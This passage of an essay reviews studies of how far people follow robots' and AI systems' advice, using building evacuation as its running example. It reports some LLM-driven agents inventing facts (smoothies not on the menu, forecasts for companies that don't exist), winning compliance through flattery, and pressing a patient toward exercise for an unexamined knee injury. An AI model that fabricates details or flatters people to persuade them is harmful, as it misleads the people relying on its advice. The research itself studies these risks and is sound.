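Adding messages to the physical study would leave little room for compliance to rise, as in Robinette's staged fire, because 95 percent of people already followed the robot. The online study had room for an effect because a crowd and a bad record had reduced following to 12 percent. The physical results also show that compliance in a simulation can be very different from compliance in a real building. Online, only 27 percent of people followed robots posted at junctions, even with no crowd and no mistake. In the real building, overall compliance was above 95 percent, although some people met robots of that kind.

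### Reasons that change when the robot is wrong

Explanations from a robot can also sharply reduce overreliance. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an online experiment in which a simulated robot scouted buildings for gunmen and chemical weapons and declared each one safe or dangerous. Participants then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear took about 30 seconds each time. Entering a dangerous building without it meant a fatal injury and restarting the mission. Each participant did three missions of eight buildings.

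For some participants the robot was always right. For others it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called a dangerous building safe in about one in six of its assessments. Some participants heard only the verdict, while others also got the robot's confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a list of what its sensors had picked up.

The paper reports how often people did what the robot recommended (*C*) and how often they made the correct choice (*D*). There were only two choices, so anyone who went against a wrong recommendation was correct. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

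*C* = (1 − *e*)R + *e*W

*D* = (1 − *e*)R + *e*(1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W = ½ + (*C* − *D*)/2*e*, and adding them gives R = (*C* + *D* − *e*)/2(1 − *e*). With *e* at one sixth, the results for the faulty robot are roughly these:

| Faulty robot gives | *C* | *D* | R | W | R − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| Verdict and confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 96% | 28% | 68 points |
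| Verdict and sensor readings | 81.5% | 87.0% | 91% | 34% | 57 points |

Explanations cut W by nearly half and raised R. Both figures are estimates, because people who had to restart may have encountered a different mix of buildings, and each group had only 18 to 31 people. But the improvement in correct choices was statistically significant for both kinds of explanation, and the share of successful missions rose from 52 percent to well over 90 percent.

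The explanations helped because the robot gave different ones when it was right than when it was wrong. The robot combined its sensor readings into a probability that the building was safe, and its software inserted either that probability or the readings into prewritten sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts at 50-50. According to its sensor models, the camera sees no gunman in 95 percent of safe buildings and 10 percent of dangerous ones, and the microphone picks up hostile talk in 15 percent of safe buildings and 60 percent of dangerous ones. If the camera sees no gunman and the microphone picks up friendly talk, the robot calculates a probability of about 95 percent that the building is safe. If the talk is hostile instead, the probability falls to about 70 percent. The robot still declares the building safe, but its explanation now gives a careful partner a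 reason to put on protective gear.

These explanations were faithful because they came from the same numbers that produced the verdict. The closest-exit message was a fixed line that the robot would have displayed whichever way it pointed. If a language model receives only the verdict and a request to justify it, its explanation isn't based on what produced the verdict either, however well written it is. Wang's participants also found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building, so they could learn how much a low confidence figure meant, whereas evacuees don't get that practice.

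Two years later, the team repeated the test with 61 students at a military college (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018, *Is It My Looks?*). The robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings in each town. When it stated its confidence, students followed it less often (78.9 percent of the time instead of 89.3) and chose correctly more often (85.1 percent instead of 69). When it didn't, the same equations put W, the share of wrong verdicts that students followed, slightly above 100 percent. That is impossible, so the published figures can't fit the equations exactly. They do suggest that students followed nearly every wrong verdict when the robot gave no confidence figure and only about a third when it did.

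Students' trust rose as their compliance fell. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.99 for robots that gave only verdicts and 5.07 for robots that stated their confidence. Students were catching more of the robot's errors, but a researcher with only the questionnaire might have concluded that explanations were producing overtrust.

People who received explanations didn't understand the robot any better, though they felt that they did. When the robot gave no explanation, 41 percent of people correctly identified which part needed repair, compared with 28 percent when it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that people without a confidence figure had to work out for themselves what was going wrong.

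The 2018 experiment also compared robots that looked like a dog with plain machines on wheels. Students trusted the dog less on the first mission, but the difference soon faded and never affected how often they followed the robot's advice. Both kinds of robot were pictures on a screen, so the result doesn't show how physical presence affects trust.

### Reasons that suit the speaker

People can find the same reason less plausible when it comes from a robot than from a person. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 Americans a picture of either a person or a small humanoid robot holding a box of cookies. The person or robot offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it, and explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility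 of this explanation 5.45 when the person gave it and 2.75 when the robot did.

When people found the story more plausible, they trusted the teller more, suspected hidden motives less, and were more likely to take the cookie. In the paper's statistical model, each additional point of plausibility multiplied the odds of taking it by 7.68. That figure doesn't describe the robot alone, because the model lets the effect differ between the person and the robot.

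It is also uncertain whether doubting the story led people to refuse the robot or refusing led them to rate the story as less plausible. Everyone in a given condition read the same story, and participants rated its plausibility only after they had decided about the cookie and defended their decision. Someone who had just refused the robot had a motive to call its story far-fetched. Lebrun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility without manipulating it, and propose an experiment directly comparing more and less plausible reasons.

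If plausibility does increase acceptance, people have some protection from robots that make strange claims, such as one that warns of smoke because it has been coughing. A language model is unlikely to make such a claim when its prompt describes the robot and its sensors. It would mention a smoke detector, which people expect a robot in an office building to know about.

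## What have studies of language-model-driven robots measured so far?

Researchers have also built many robots that speak through a language model instead of a script and tested them with people, mostly to find out whether people like them. None of the studies below reports how often people followed a robot's wrong advice, although people could have done so in some of them.

### What the field counts

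*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models, including a few simulated robots in virtual reality. It sorted the studies' measures into nine categories: speed, accuracy, the performance of the language model itself, users' experience, perceived intelligence, humanlikeness, usability, safety and mental workload. The reviewers did not find reliance common enough to give it its own category, though a study may have recorded it under another heading, such as accuracy.

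In these studies, "safety" usually means perceived safety, which researchers often measure with the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales for robots. On the safety items, people rate how anxious or relaxed they felt, for example. An employee who felt relaxed while a robot sent her into a smoky stairwell would give it a high score. The category also covers inappropriate remarks and physical accidents, but not whether people come to harm by believing the robot.

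The review by Wang, Xu and colleagues says that language models often make overtrust and overreliance worse. It cites five papers in support, on a wellbeing coach that recovers from misunderstandings, a learning robot for families, a robot that asks questions in university classes, the body language of people who need an explanation, and a robot designed to be curious. The review gives no figures from any of them on how many people followed wrong advice. It also doesn't provide a comparison with robots that don't use language models, which the word "worse" implies. The statement is best read as a warning from people who know the field well. Their reasons are sensible, since humanlike behaviour invites more trust than the system deserves and a confident manner can hide uncertainty, but the claim still needs to be tested by experiment.

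In some of the reviewed work, an experimenter approves the model's replies before the robot speaks them, or selects the content beforehand. This protects participants, but it makes overreliance harder to study because it removes the mistakes researchers need to measure W, the share of wrong instructions that people follow.

The reviewers ran their search in July 2025, so the review doesn't cover the 2026 experiments described below.

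### The same model with and without a body

In an early experiment, reported in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in three forms: a text chat, a voice, and a Pepper robot that gestured as it talked. For the voice version, the researchers hid Pepper behind a black screen, so the two spoken versions sounded the same.

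Each person did one of four tasks with all three versions: making up a story, choosing what to pack for a trip, haggling over a second-hand item, or learning to make a café drink. The researchers measured satisfaction, impressions of the agent, the length of what people typed or said, and the number of failures. People were more satisfied with the text chat than with the hidden voice, and marginally more satisfied than with the robot. Failures were most common with the voice and least common with text. Ratings of intelligence and likeability did not differ significantly.

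People could easily have followed wrong advice in this experiment. In the drinks task, only the agent knew the recipe, so participants would have had trouble spotting a wrong step. For the packing task, the researchers had a rough standard of correctness, based on items that travel websites list as essential. But they grouped the model's false or nonsensical statements with misheard speech and interruptions as "failures", and did not report whether anyone acted on those statements. One participant remembered Pepper suggesting a tray to ski on, found this odd, and felt less engaged afterwards, much as people turned against scripted robots that made obvious mistakes.

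The interviews give some reason to think that a robot's presence discourages checking. Four people making drinks said Pepper's social cues and presence made them more receptive to its instructions, and one wanted to impress it because it was watching. A participant in the story task felt pressure to answer the robot right away and came up with "more random stuff" than in the text chat. A participant choosing what to pack could not remember what Pepper had said by the time it finished. These remarks come from a handful of people, since each task had only about eight participants. Kim, Lee and Mutlu had also shown everyone examples of disagreeing with the agent and asking it follow-up questions, which probably made them more critical than a visitor who meets a robot in a corridor.

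A later comparison, Biswas and Murray's *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, was much more favorable to the robot. Its 32 participants each talked to Pepper and to a laptop running the same Llama model. They rated Pepper higher for naturalness, comfort, engagement and sense of connection, and all of them preferred it.

They also rated Pepper's replies as more relevant (*p* = 0.027). This is the most interesting result for overtrust because the same model wrote the replies on both machines. If a body makes ordinary replies seem more relevant, it might do the same for a false sentence about smoke. But people who try two machines in a row and clearly enjoy one more may simply rate it higher on everything. The conversations also weren't identical. And the outcomes were questionnaire ratings, so they don't show whether people would have acted on Pepper's advice more readily than on the laptop's.

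The two studies disagree partly because they compared the robot with different things. The text chat in the first study had an advantage over a talking laptop because people who type can't be misheard. That study's hidden voice is a better test of the effect of physical presence, but hiding Pepper also hid the movements that showed people when it had finished speaking. Participants then talked at the wrong moment and ran into more failures. Any advantage of the visible robot could therefore come from smoother turn-taking rather than persuasion.

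### A robot that argues for the least popular option

Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, recorded whether people changed their decisions after talking with a live Pepper robot running GPT-4 Turbo. Each of the 12 participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. After each decision, Pepper argued for the option the person had given the least. The participant could question it for as long as they liked and then divide the resources again.

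People went along with the robot, Pepper, in 22 of 36 attempts, or 61 percent. They did so in nine of 12 attempts for food, seven of 12 for lessons and six of 12 for charities. The amount they gave to the least favoured option rose by 32 percent on average, but the starting amounts were small. A 32 percent rise on a 20-franc donation is a little over six francs. Pepper usually asked for modest changes, such as another ten francs or one or two more lessons.

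The model generated its own arguments, which were mostly short. Pepper told one participant that health crises were urgent and global, so it might make sense to give more to the health charity. It gave longer explanations only when people asked for them. It complimented people throughout, whether or not they followed its suggestions. The developers prompted it to keep arguing, but it didn't always do so. It stopped arguing with two participants, even when they asked for its opinion, but continued with a third who had already refused twice.

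Twelve people are too few for a statistical conclusion, and Vonschallen and colleagues draw none. Even if the 36 attempts had involved 36 different people, a rate of 61 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 45 to 75 percent. The uncertainty is larger because each person contributed three attempts. The researchers assigned four participants to each of three versions of Pepper: one undressed, one in a jacket and glasses, and one in the same outfit with a prompt that described it as a professional adviser. The average increase was 46 percent for the undressed robot, 22 percent for the dressed one and 37 percent for the dressed one with the prompt, but two unusual participants may account for the undressed robot's high figure.

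Even with a larger sample, the study could not have separated the effect of Pepper's reasons from the effect of being asked to reconsider, because Pepper gave reasons in almost every attempt and no comparison group heard its suggestions without them. Some people might have evened out their choices on a second try without any robot. There was also no right way to divide money among fictional charities, so the 61 percent is neither R nor W.

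One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said afterwards that it had not been persuasive at all because it felt too robotic. Her case illustrates why researchers need to record behaviour.

### What a persuasive agent knows

The same group then asked what information makes such an agent persuasive. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) distinguishes knowledge about the agent itself (its role and personality), about the user, and about the situation. In the paper's model, this knowledge shapes what the agent says. What the agent says then shapes what people think of the agent and its message, which affects whether they comply.

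*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, June 2026) tested this model on a screen. The 113 people in the analysis typed messages at home to "Charlie", a chat agent that ran GPT-4o-mini and looked like the robot Pepper. Charlie answered in text and played recorded clips of the real robot's gestures. The tasks again involved dividing resources, this time among training programmes, meal plans and fictional companies, and Charlie again argued for whatever people had favoured least.

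People complied in 45.8 percent of conversations. It is tempting to set this beside the 61 percent for the live Pepper and credit the difference to the robot's body, but the two studies used different models, tasks and participants, and the first had only 12 people. The sizes of the shifts look even further apart, at 8.6 percent online and 32 percent in the room. Most of that gap may come from arithmetic, because the online study measured

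(final amount − initial amount) / (maximum amount − initial amount)

Raising the amount for a charity from 20 francs to 26.40 is a 32 percent increase, but on the online study's scale it is a shift of 6.40 out of a possible 80, or 8 percent. So the live robot and the chat agent may have moved people by about the same amount.

The shifts seemed somewhat larger when Charlie had more than basic instructions. The average shift was 6.4 percent with basic instructions alone, 9.3 percent with details of the options, and 11.0 percent with information about the user, such as age and earlier conversations. The statistical analysis linked both kinds of information to larger shifts, but the result for details of the options fell just short of significance in an alternative version.

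Charlie's behavior without those details bears more directly on overtrust. Vonschallen and colleagues read 72 of the conversations and found that Charlie gave specific arguments in 84.6 percent of its messages when it had the details. It still did so in 59.2 percent when it lacked them, and some of its claims were false. It recommended smoothies that weren't on the menu and exercises that weren't in the training plans, and it sometimes quoted growth forecasts for companies that don't exist. A robot that receives "west stairs" from a route planner, but not the map, lacks details in much the same way.

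The researchers logged both what Charlie wrote and what people did next, so those conversations could show whether an invented fact moves people as much as a real one, but they did not report that comparison. They found no reliable link between specific arguments in general and larger shifts. Vague arguments, such as spreading resources more evenly, made people think less of the messages but had no clear effect on their choices. Compliments were the only feature that went with larger shifts, so some of the persuasion that seems to come from good reasons may come from a pleasant manner. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of conversations with 24 people, but it fits the finding of Jones and colleagues that flattery went with more successful persuasion.

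These results also complicate Vonschallen and colleagues' suggestion that restricting what an agent knows about users and situations may help prevent manipulation. Restricting what it knows about the user seems reasonable. But an agent that knows less about the situation may make up the missing details, so it could be slightly less persuasive and much more often wrong. The proposal to give an agent information about its own limits looks safer for a robot giving directions.

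In *Never say never*, a second 2026 study from the group, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues had ChatGPT play a robot that tries to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The study involved no actual robot or live conversation. The patient's lines were the same in every dialogue. The patient is first not in the mood, then still not up for it, then has a painful knee, and finally feels a flu coming on.

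In all 14 dialogues, the model stopped urging the patient to go once the patient mentioned the flu. But when the patient mentioned knee pain, most of the replies suggested that an adjusted session might help, and three strongly recommended one. In one dialogue, the model explained that targeted exercises could strengthen the muscles around the knee and reduce inflammation. That is true of many painful knees, but the researchers had given the model no information about this one, and they point out that such advice could have harmed the patient. The model had used a general fact about physiotherapy to justify advice about a particular injury. It might similarly use a general fact about fires to justify sending people to a particular staircase.

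In the study, 27 Swiss adults read five of the dialogues and rated, among other things, whether each message would have convinced them. They found the model more persuasive when it was prompted to be assertive and expressive, and when it was given the patient's age and former profession. Adding details about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, possibly because the model already had that information. (The paper numbers the user-information and physiotherapy dialogues in one order in its list and in the reverse order in its account of the ratings, probably by mistake, so it is somewhat unclear which dialogue produced which result.) Almost all the raters had had good experiences of physiotherapy, and none of them had to decide whether to follow the advice for a sore knee.

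### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

Of these studies, the one closest to testing safety advice used a robot with no language model. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people each watched one of four scripted online videos of Furhat, a robot with a humanlike head. In the video, filmed from the user's point of view, the user comes home and asks the robot to record a training session. The robot adds that it is 4 PM and time to take their medication, but the user remembers the medication time as 5 PM.

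When the user questioned this, one version of the robot used its records to explain itself, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account, while the other only stated the time. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. Half the participants saw one that greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured. Participants then imagined being the user and chose what to do.

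Of the 176 participants, 113 (64 percent) chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. The researchers call this a tendency towards overtrust, partly because significantly more than half of those who picked one of the two times picked the robot's. But half isn't the right benchmark, because the study doesn't establish which time was correct, and a robot that keeps a written schedule may well be more reliable than someone's memory. As in the evacuation game with two equally good exits, the 64 percent is a compliance rate that can't be split into R and W.

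When the robot gave an explanation, 52 of 88 people (59 percent) accepted the time it suggested, compared with 61 of 88 (69 percent) when it gave none. The difference is not statistically significant, with an interval from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 4, so the study can't show that the explanation reduced compliance. It does make a large increase unlikely for this particular explanation.

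The explanation clearly did change what people thought had gone wrong. This table gives the most common answers, along with how often the people who gave each answer followed the robot:

| Most likely cause of the mismatch | Without explanation | With explanation | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50.0% | 21.6% | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| The robot was at fault | 20.5% | 19.3% | 16 of 35 (46%) |
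| Someone else changed the information | 4.5% | 35.2% | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| The clocks had changed | 12.5% | 5.7% | 10 of 16 (63%) |

When the robot insisted on 4 PM without explanation, half the participants blamed the user's memory. When it mentioned the shared account, many realised that a partner or child could have edited the schedule, and people who suspected this mostly went with the remembered time. If people who suspected a given cause had followed the robot at the same rate with and without an explanation, the change in suspected causes would have lowered compliance by about 15 points, close to the 10-point drop the study found.

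That account is plausible but uncertain. Participants chose a time before giving their reasons, so some who had already sided with the robot may have blamed the user to justify their choice. The better evidence for overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who thought the robot was at fault still did what it said, though some of them may have thought an hour either way wouldn't matter much.

By contrast, the sociable robot persuaded more people than the plain one (70 percent versus 58 percent), but this difference could also be due to chance. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, or between the people who followed the robot and those who didn't.

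Participants saw the robot only on video, and they had no memory of a medication time themselves, only the video's account of what a fictional user remembered. Both differences would matter in a home or a corridor. People may defend their own memory more firmly than a stranger's, although the students in the drone experiment often went against what they had just seen when a robot disagreed.

The script also gave this robot an unusually useful explanation, which described where its information came from and so revealed how an error might have occurred. A language model could produce a similar explanation if the robot's software supplied the schedule's history. If the model received only "4 PM" and a request to reassure the user, it might write that people often misremember their medication times. That statement is true and sounds considerate, and it would lead the user to the explanation associated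 with the most compliance.

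## When do a robot's reasons do more good than harm?

A robot that never gives reasons can't give false ones, but people also ignore correct instructions, and a reason can prevent that. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients with help from an AI. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time if their trust in it was low and 40 percent of the time if their trust was higher. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right three times out of four. They went against the advice in 30.5 percent of their decisions, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. An employee who hears only "west stairs" may likewise follow her colleagues east, and if there really is smoke in the east stairwell, telling her so could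 save her life.

### The trade-off as a formula

Let *p* be the share of instructions that are right. *B* is the benefit of following a right instruction instead of ignoring it, and *L* is the loss from following a wrong one. The average net gain from adding a reason is then

*p* × (rise in R) × *B* − (1 − *p*) × (rise in W) × *L*

which is positive when

*L*/*B* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(rise in R)/(rise in W)]

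In the experiment with Theta, the fictitious language model, explanations without sources raised *R* by 11.0 points and *W* by 4.6. Suppose a robot's reasons had the same effects, and the robot gave 1,000 instructions, 95 percent of them right. People would follow about 105 more of the 950 right instructions and about two more of the 50 wrong ones, so giving reasons would do more good than harm unless *L* was more than about 45 times *B*. If only 80 percent of the instructions were right, people would follow 88 more right ones and nine more wrong ones, and the limit would fall to about 10 times *B*.

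These rises come from trivia questions on a screen, so the results only illustrate the method and are unsuitable for configuring a real robot. The rise in W is also uncertain. If it were 11 points, near the top of its 95 percent interval, the thresholds would drop from 45 and 10 to 19 and 4.

*B* and *L* depend on the building. They are equal in a corridor with two stairwells, where anyone who doesn't go west goes east, because following a wrong instruction takes a person into the same smoke that a right one would have helped her avoid. If they are equal and reasons raise compliance by the amounts above, reasons would do more good than harm even if the robot were right only 30 percent of the time. A robot that bad shouldn't be giving directions at all, but the formula only compares instructions that come with reasons to bare instructions. *L* can be far larger than *B* if most right instructions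 matter little. For example, following the robot may save half a minute at most when both stairwells are safe, but one wrong instruction in a real fire could kill someone.

The formula leaves out the time everyone spends listening, including people who would have obeyed anyway, and the false beliefs people form when a right instruction comes with a false reason. Still, it suggests that designers should look for changes that lower *W* without lowering *R*, since these are improvements whatever the values of *B* and *L*.

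### Hearing a reason instead of reading it

Most experiments on such designs used text, and speech changes how people can use a reason. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared spoken and written explanations in a fast-paced game that people played with a software partner. Several players with written explanations didn't notice them until later sessions, while everyone noticed the spoken ones, so a spoken reason is hard to miss, at least when no alarm drowns it out. The two groups scored about the same and found the game equally demanding, though there were only 24 players.

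A spoken explanation may be harder to check than a written one. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated the same responses as either text or audio. One story broke a rule about its structure, which readers could see at a glance but listeners missed after 72 seconds of narration. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that readers generally have an advantage when content can be verified.

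Making the robot sound more mechanical probably wouldn't help much. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed themselves with the help of a spoken AI that had either a humanlike or a machine-like voice. What the AI said affected their decisions, but the style of its voice had no detectable effect. The paper recommends matching the confidence of the wording to the reliability of the advice.

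### Admitting doubt

People treat an answer with no sign of doubt as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could accept an answer from an AI called Marvin or look it up themselves. They accepted nearly 90 percent of answers both when Marvin expressed certainty and when it gave only the answer. When Marvin expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90 percent of the time. A robot that only tells people to take the west stairs will therefore probably sound confident.

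In another version of the experiment, participants learned whether Marvin had been right, and its expressions of doubt matched its accuracy. After about 20 rounds, they accepted 99 percent of its confident answers and 1 percent of its doubtful ones. But people who used an overconfident Marvin began to rely on doubtful answers when they shouldn't have. This matters because *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models writing in English have tended to be less accurate when they express certainty. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is harder to work out how uncertain a language model should be than it was for older prediction systems.

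Even well-placed doubt may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. In another, people followed confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, but this didn't help because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An employee in an unfamiliar corridor is in a similar position. The scouting robot's confidence figures did cut W sharply, but its human partners had practice with them and could put on protective gear when in doubt.

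Suppose a hedge makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction, whether it is right or wrong. If the robot hedges only on instructions that have a 60 percent chance of being right, people lose 6*B* and avoid 4*L* for every 100 such instructions, so hedging helps when *L* is more than 1.5 times *B*. For instructions that are right 95 percent of the time, *L* would have to be more than 19 times *B*. In the corridor, where *L* equals *B*, hedging would do more harm than good in both cases. There, "I'm not sure, but try the west stairs" is useful only if it prompts the employee to look for smoke before she opens the door.

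If an alarm drowns out a robot's "I'm not sure, but", the listener hears a confident instruction. Robots can also show doubt through displays or hesitant movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reviews work on both, including a robot arm that imitated the way people hesitate when they reach for the same object as someone else. People could see a robot hesitate during an alarm, but those who have never seen one do so may think it has broken down.

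### Deciding before the robot speaks

Another way to reduce overreliance is to have people answer before they get advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 316 people who prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. It always gave a short reason, naming an intermediate symptom that led to its choice. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others answered first and could then change their answers. Half had a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if they had answered first.

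| | W, no timer | Time per alien, no timer | W, with timer | Time per alien, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% | 76 s | 59% | 41 s |
| Own answer first | 36% | 79 s | 44% | 55 s |

W here includes accepting the inferior medicines. Under time pressure, answering first lowered W by 15 points. Accuracy was similar, at 76 percent for people who answered first and 74 percent for the others. These accuracy figures don't show whether people who answered first also rejected more good advice.

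The rise from 41 to 59 percent is more worrying for a robot guiding people in a fire. It suggests that time pressure alone makes people accept more bad advice, even when it comes with a reason they could check. Swaroop and colleagues found only a small, non-significant rise, from 51 to 56 percent, in an earlier experiment where the same people worked both with and without a timer. They suspect that people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was gone. Neither experiment had a group that received advice without a reason, so they don't show whether time pressure makes reasons more persuasive.

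Under the timer, answering first took people 14 seconds longer per alien, which would be a long delay during a fire. Answering first might also make people too stubborn. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people given less time to revise their first answer usually relied on the AI less, so they could ignore a correct warning.

Employees could instead decide in advance which way to go. If managers walk new staff down both stairwells on their first day, an employee in the corridor can compare the robot's directions with what she already knows. No experiment has tested this with robots, but it fits the finding that people who were confident in a right answer were better at resisting GPT-4.5's wrong arguments.

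Prompts that force people to think don't always work either. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong has reduced overreliance, but people often disliked the most effective prompts. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed. These interventions may also help some people more than others. When Swaroop and colleagues gave people hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55 to 70 percent among the half who relied most on bad advice. The other half had no similar gain. A robot guiding a stranger wouldn't know which group that person belonged to.

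### Adjusting to the listener's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried giving people explanations only when their trust looked too low or too high. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, chose again, learned who was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI's next answer came with an argument in its favour if trust was below 5, and with reasons why the AI might be wrong if trust was above 8.

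In one experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with the help of Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. Half of them got explanations adapted to their trust, and the other half got none. The table covers only questions where the participant had initially disagreed with the model:

| | No explanations | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| R when trust was low | 34.9% | 55.6% |
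| W when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| R − W, low and high trust combined | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |

The paper reports the share of right answers that people rejected (100 percent minus R) and the share of wrong answers they accepted (W). These add up to 100 percent minus (R − W), so the last row follows from the published total. Discrimination nearly doubled when the adapted assistant gave explanations.

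The comparison is slightly unfair, because each explanation could change how much people trusted the model later. The low-trust moments in the two groups may therefore have involved different people and questions. But experiments using a simulated AI with fixed accuracy showed the same pattern for science questions and for the doctors' diagnoses.

Those experiments also give a reason not to explain every instruction. The doctors became less accurate when the AI always argued for its answer, but more accurate when it argued only while their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are always given explanations see many misleading ones and stop trusting explanations.

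Little of this procedure would work during an evacuation. The robot has no time to collect trust ratings, and people don't learn whether its last instruction was right. Software that estimated trust from the record of earlier answers did poorly, and its estimates had a correlation of at most 0.51 with people's ratings. People who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Part of the benefit may come from the wait, because a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

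A robot could instead watch what people do and give its reason only to someone who starts walking the other way. This would save time and could raise R. But if the robot is wrong, the person walking away is right, and a fluent reason might persuade her to follow the robot. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant has a similar weakness, since it treats low trust as a mistake to correct even when the AI deserves low trust.

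### Splitting the advice by its evidence

A robot could also tell people separately what each kind of evidence indicates, such as "My camera shows clear air in the west stairwell, and the smoke detector there is quiet." *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea with the used cars. GPT-5.1 judged each price once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some people also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of those who saw the separate verdicts, and half of those who didn't, also received written explanations.

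| | R | W | R − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts added | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |

The top two rows and the bottom two divide the same 240 people in different ways.

Splitting the advice made people follow it more whether it was right or wrong, and the rises in both R and W were statistically significant. Explanations raised R by about as much. The small rise in W could be chance, although the data are also compatible with a rise of about 8 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that for a robot that is right 95 percent of the time, explanations would do more good than harm until *L* reaches about 39 times *B*, but splitting the advice would do so only until *L* reaches about 15 times *B*. The figure for explanations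 is close to the one from trivia questions, which is mildly reassuring, but this was another written task, and people had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car.

The harm came from cases where the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. In those cases, seeing the separate verdicts raised R from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and W from 62.5 to 75.0 percent. People treated the agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed. When the separate verdicts conflicted, seeing them barely changed what people did.

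The same model had produced both verdicts, so the two could easily share an error. A robot's sources can overlap in the same way. If its route planner works from an old map, the planner repeats the map's mistakes, so "My map and my route planner both point west" is really one piece of evidence. The paper proposes showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, but nobody has tested this. A robot would have to fit that explanation into a sentence such as "My map shows the west stairs open, but my camera sees smoke there," which is short enough to say during an alarm and gives the listener something to look for.

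### Reasons people can check by looking

The explanations of car prices described how the AI reached its conclusion but added no new evidence about the car. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work suggesting that such explanations can make people less likely to notice large errors, because they focus on the model's reasoning instead of the case itself. A robot could instead direct people's attention to the building, for example by saying "Take the stairs under the green sign behind you." This takes about three seconds to say, and the listener can check part of it by turning her head.

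No experiment appears to have tested a robot that gives reasons like this. The closest evidence is the maze experiment, where a drawn route through a wall exposed the AI's mistake and a written list of turns did not. A simple model shows what would have to be true for the idea to work. Suppose a share *k* of people look, and follow the robot only if what they see fits its reason. The chance that it fits is *a* when the instruction is right and *b* when it is wrong. Everyone else follows at some rate *f* in either case. Then

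R = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*f*

W = *kb* + (1 − *k*)*f*

R − W = *k*(*a* − *b*)

Discrimination depends on how many people look and on how much what they see differs between right and wrong instructions. In an invented example, suppose 60 percent of people look and follow only if what they see fits the robot's reason, while 80 percent of the others follow regardless. If the robot says "You can see through the glass that the west stairs are clear", what people see might fit the reason 95 percent of the time when the instruction is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong. Then 89 percent of people follow a right instruction (R) and 38 percent follow a wrong one (W).

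The green sign could do much worse if there is one over each stairwell door, because everyone who looks will find a sign, whether the instruction is right or wrong. R and W are then both 92 percent, and people who check are more likely to go the wrong way than those who don't. A sign is good evidence only if it never lights up over an unsafe stairwell and gets its information from sources the robot doesn't use. Otherwise, a faulty smoke detector could make both of them wrong.

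Even an uninformative sign might help by getting the listener to look away from the robot and see the exit. People overlooked exits in both the staged fire and the library.

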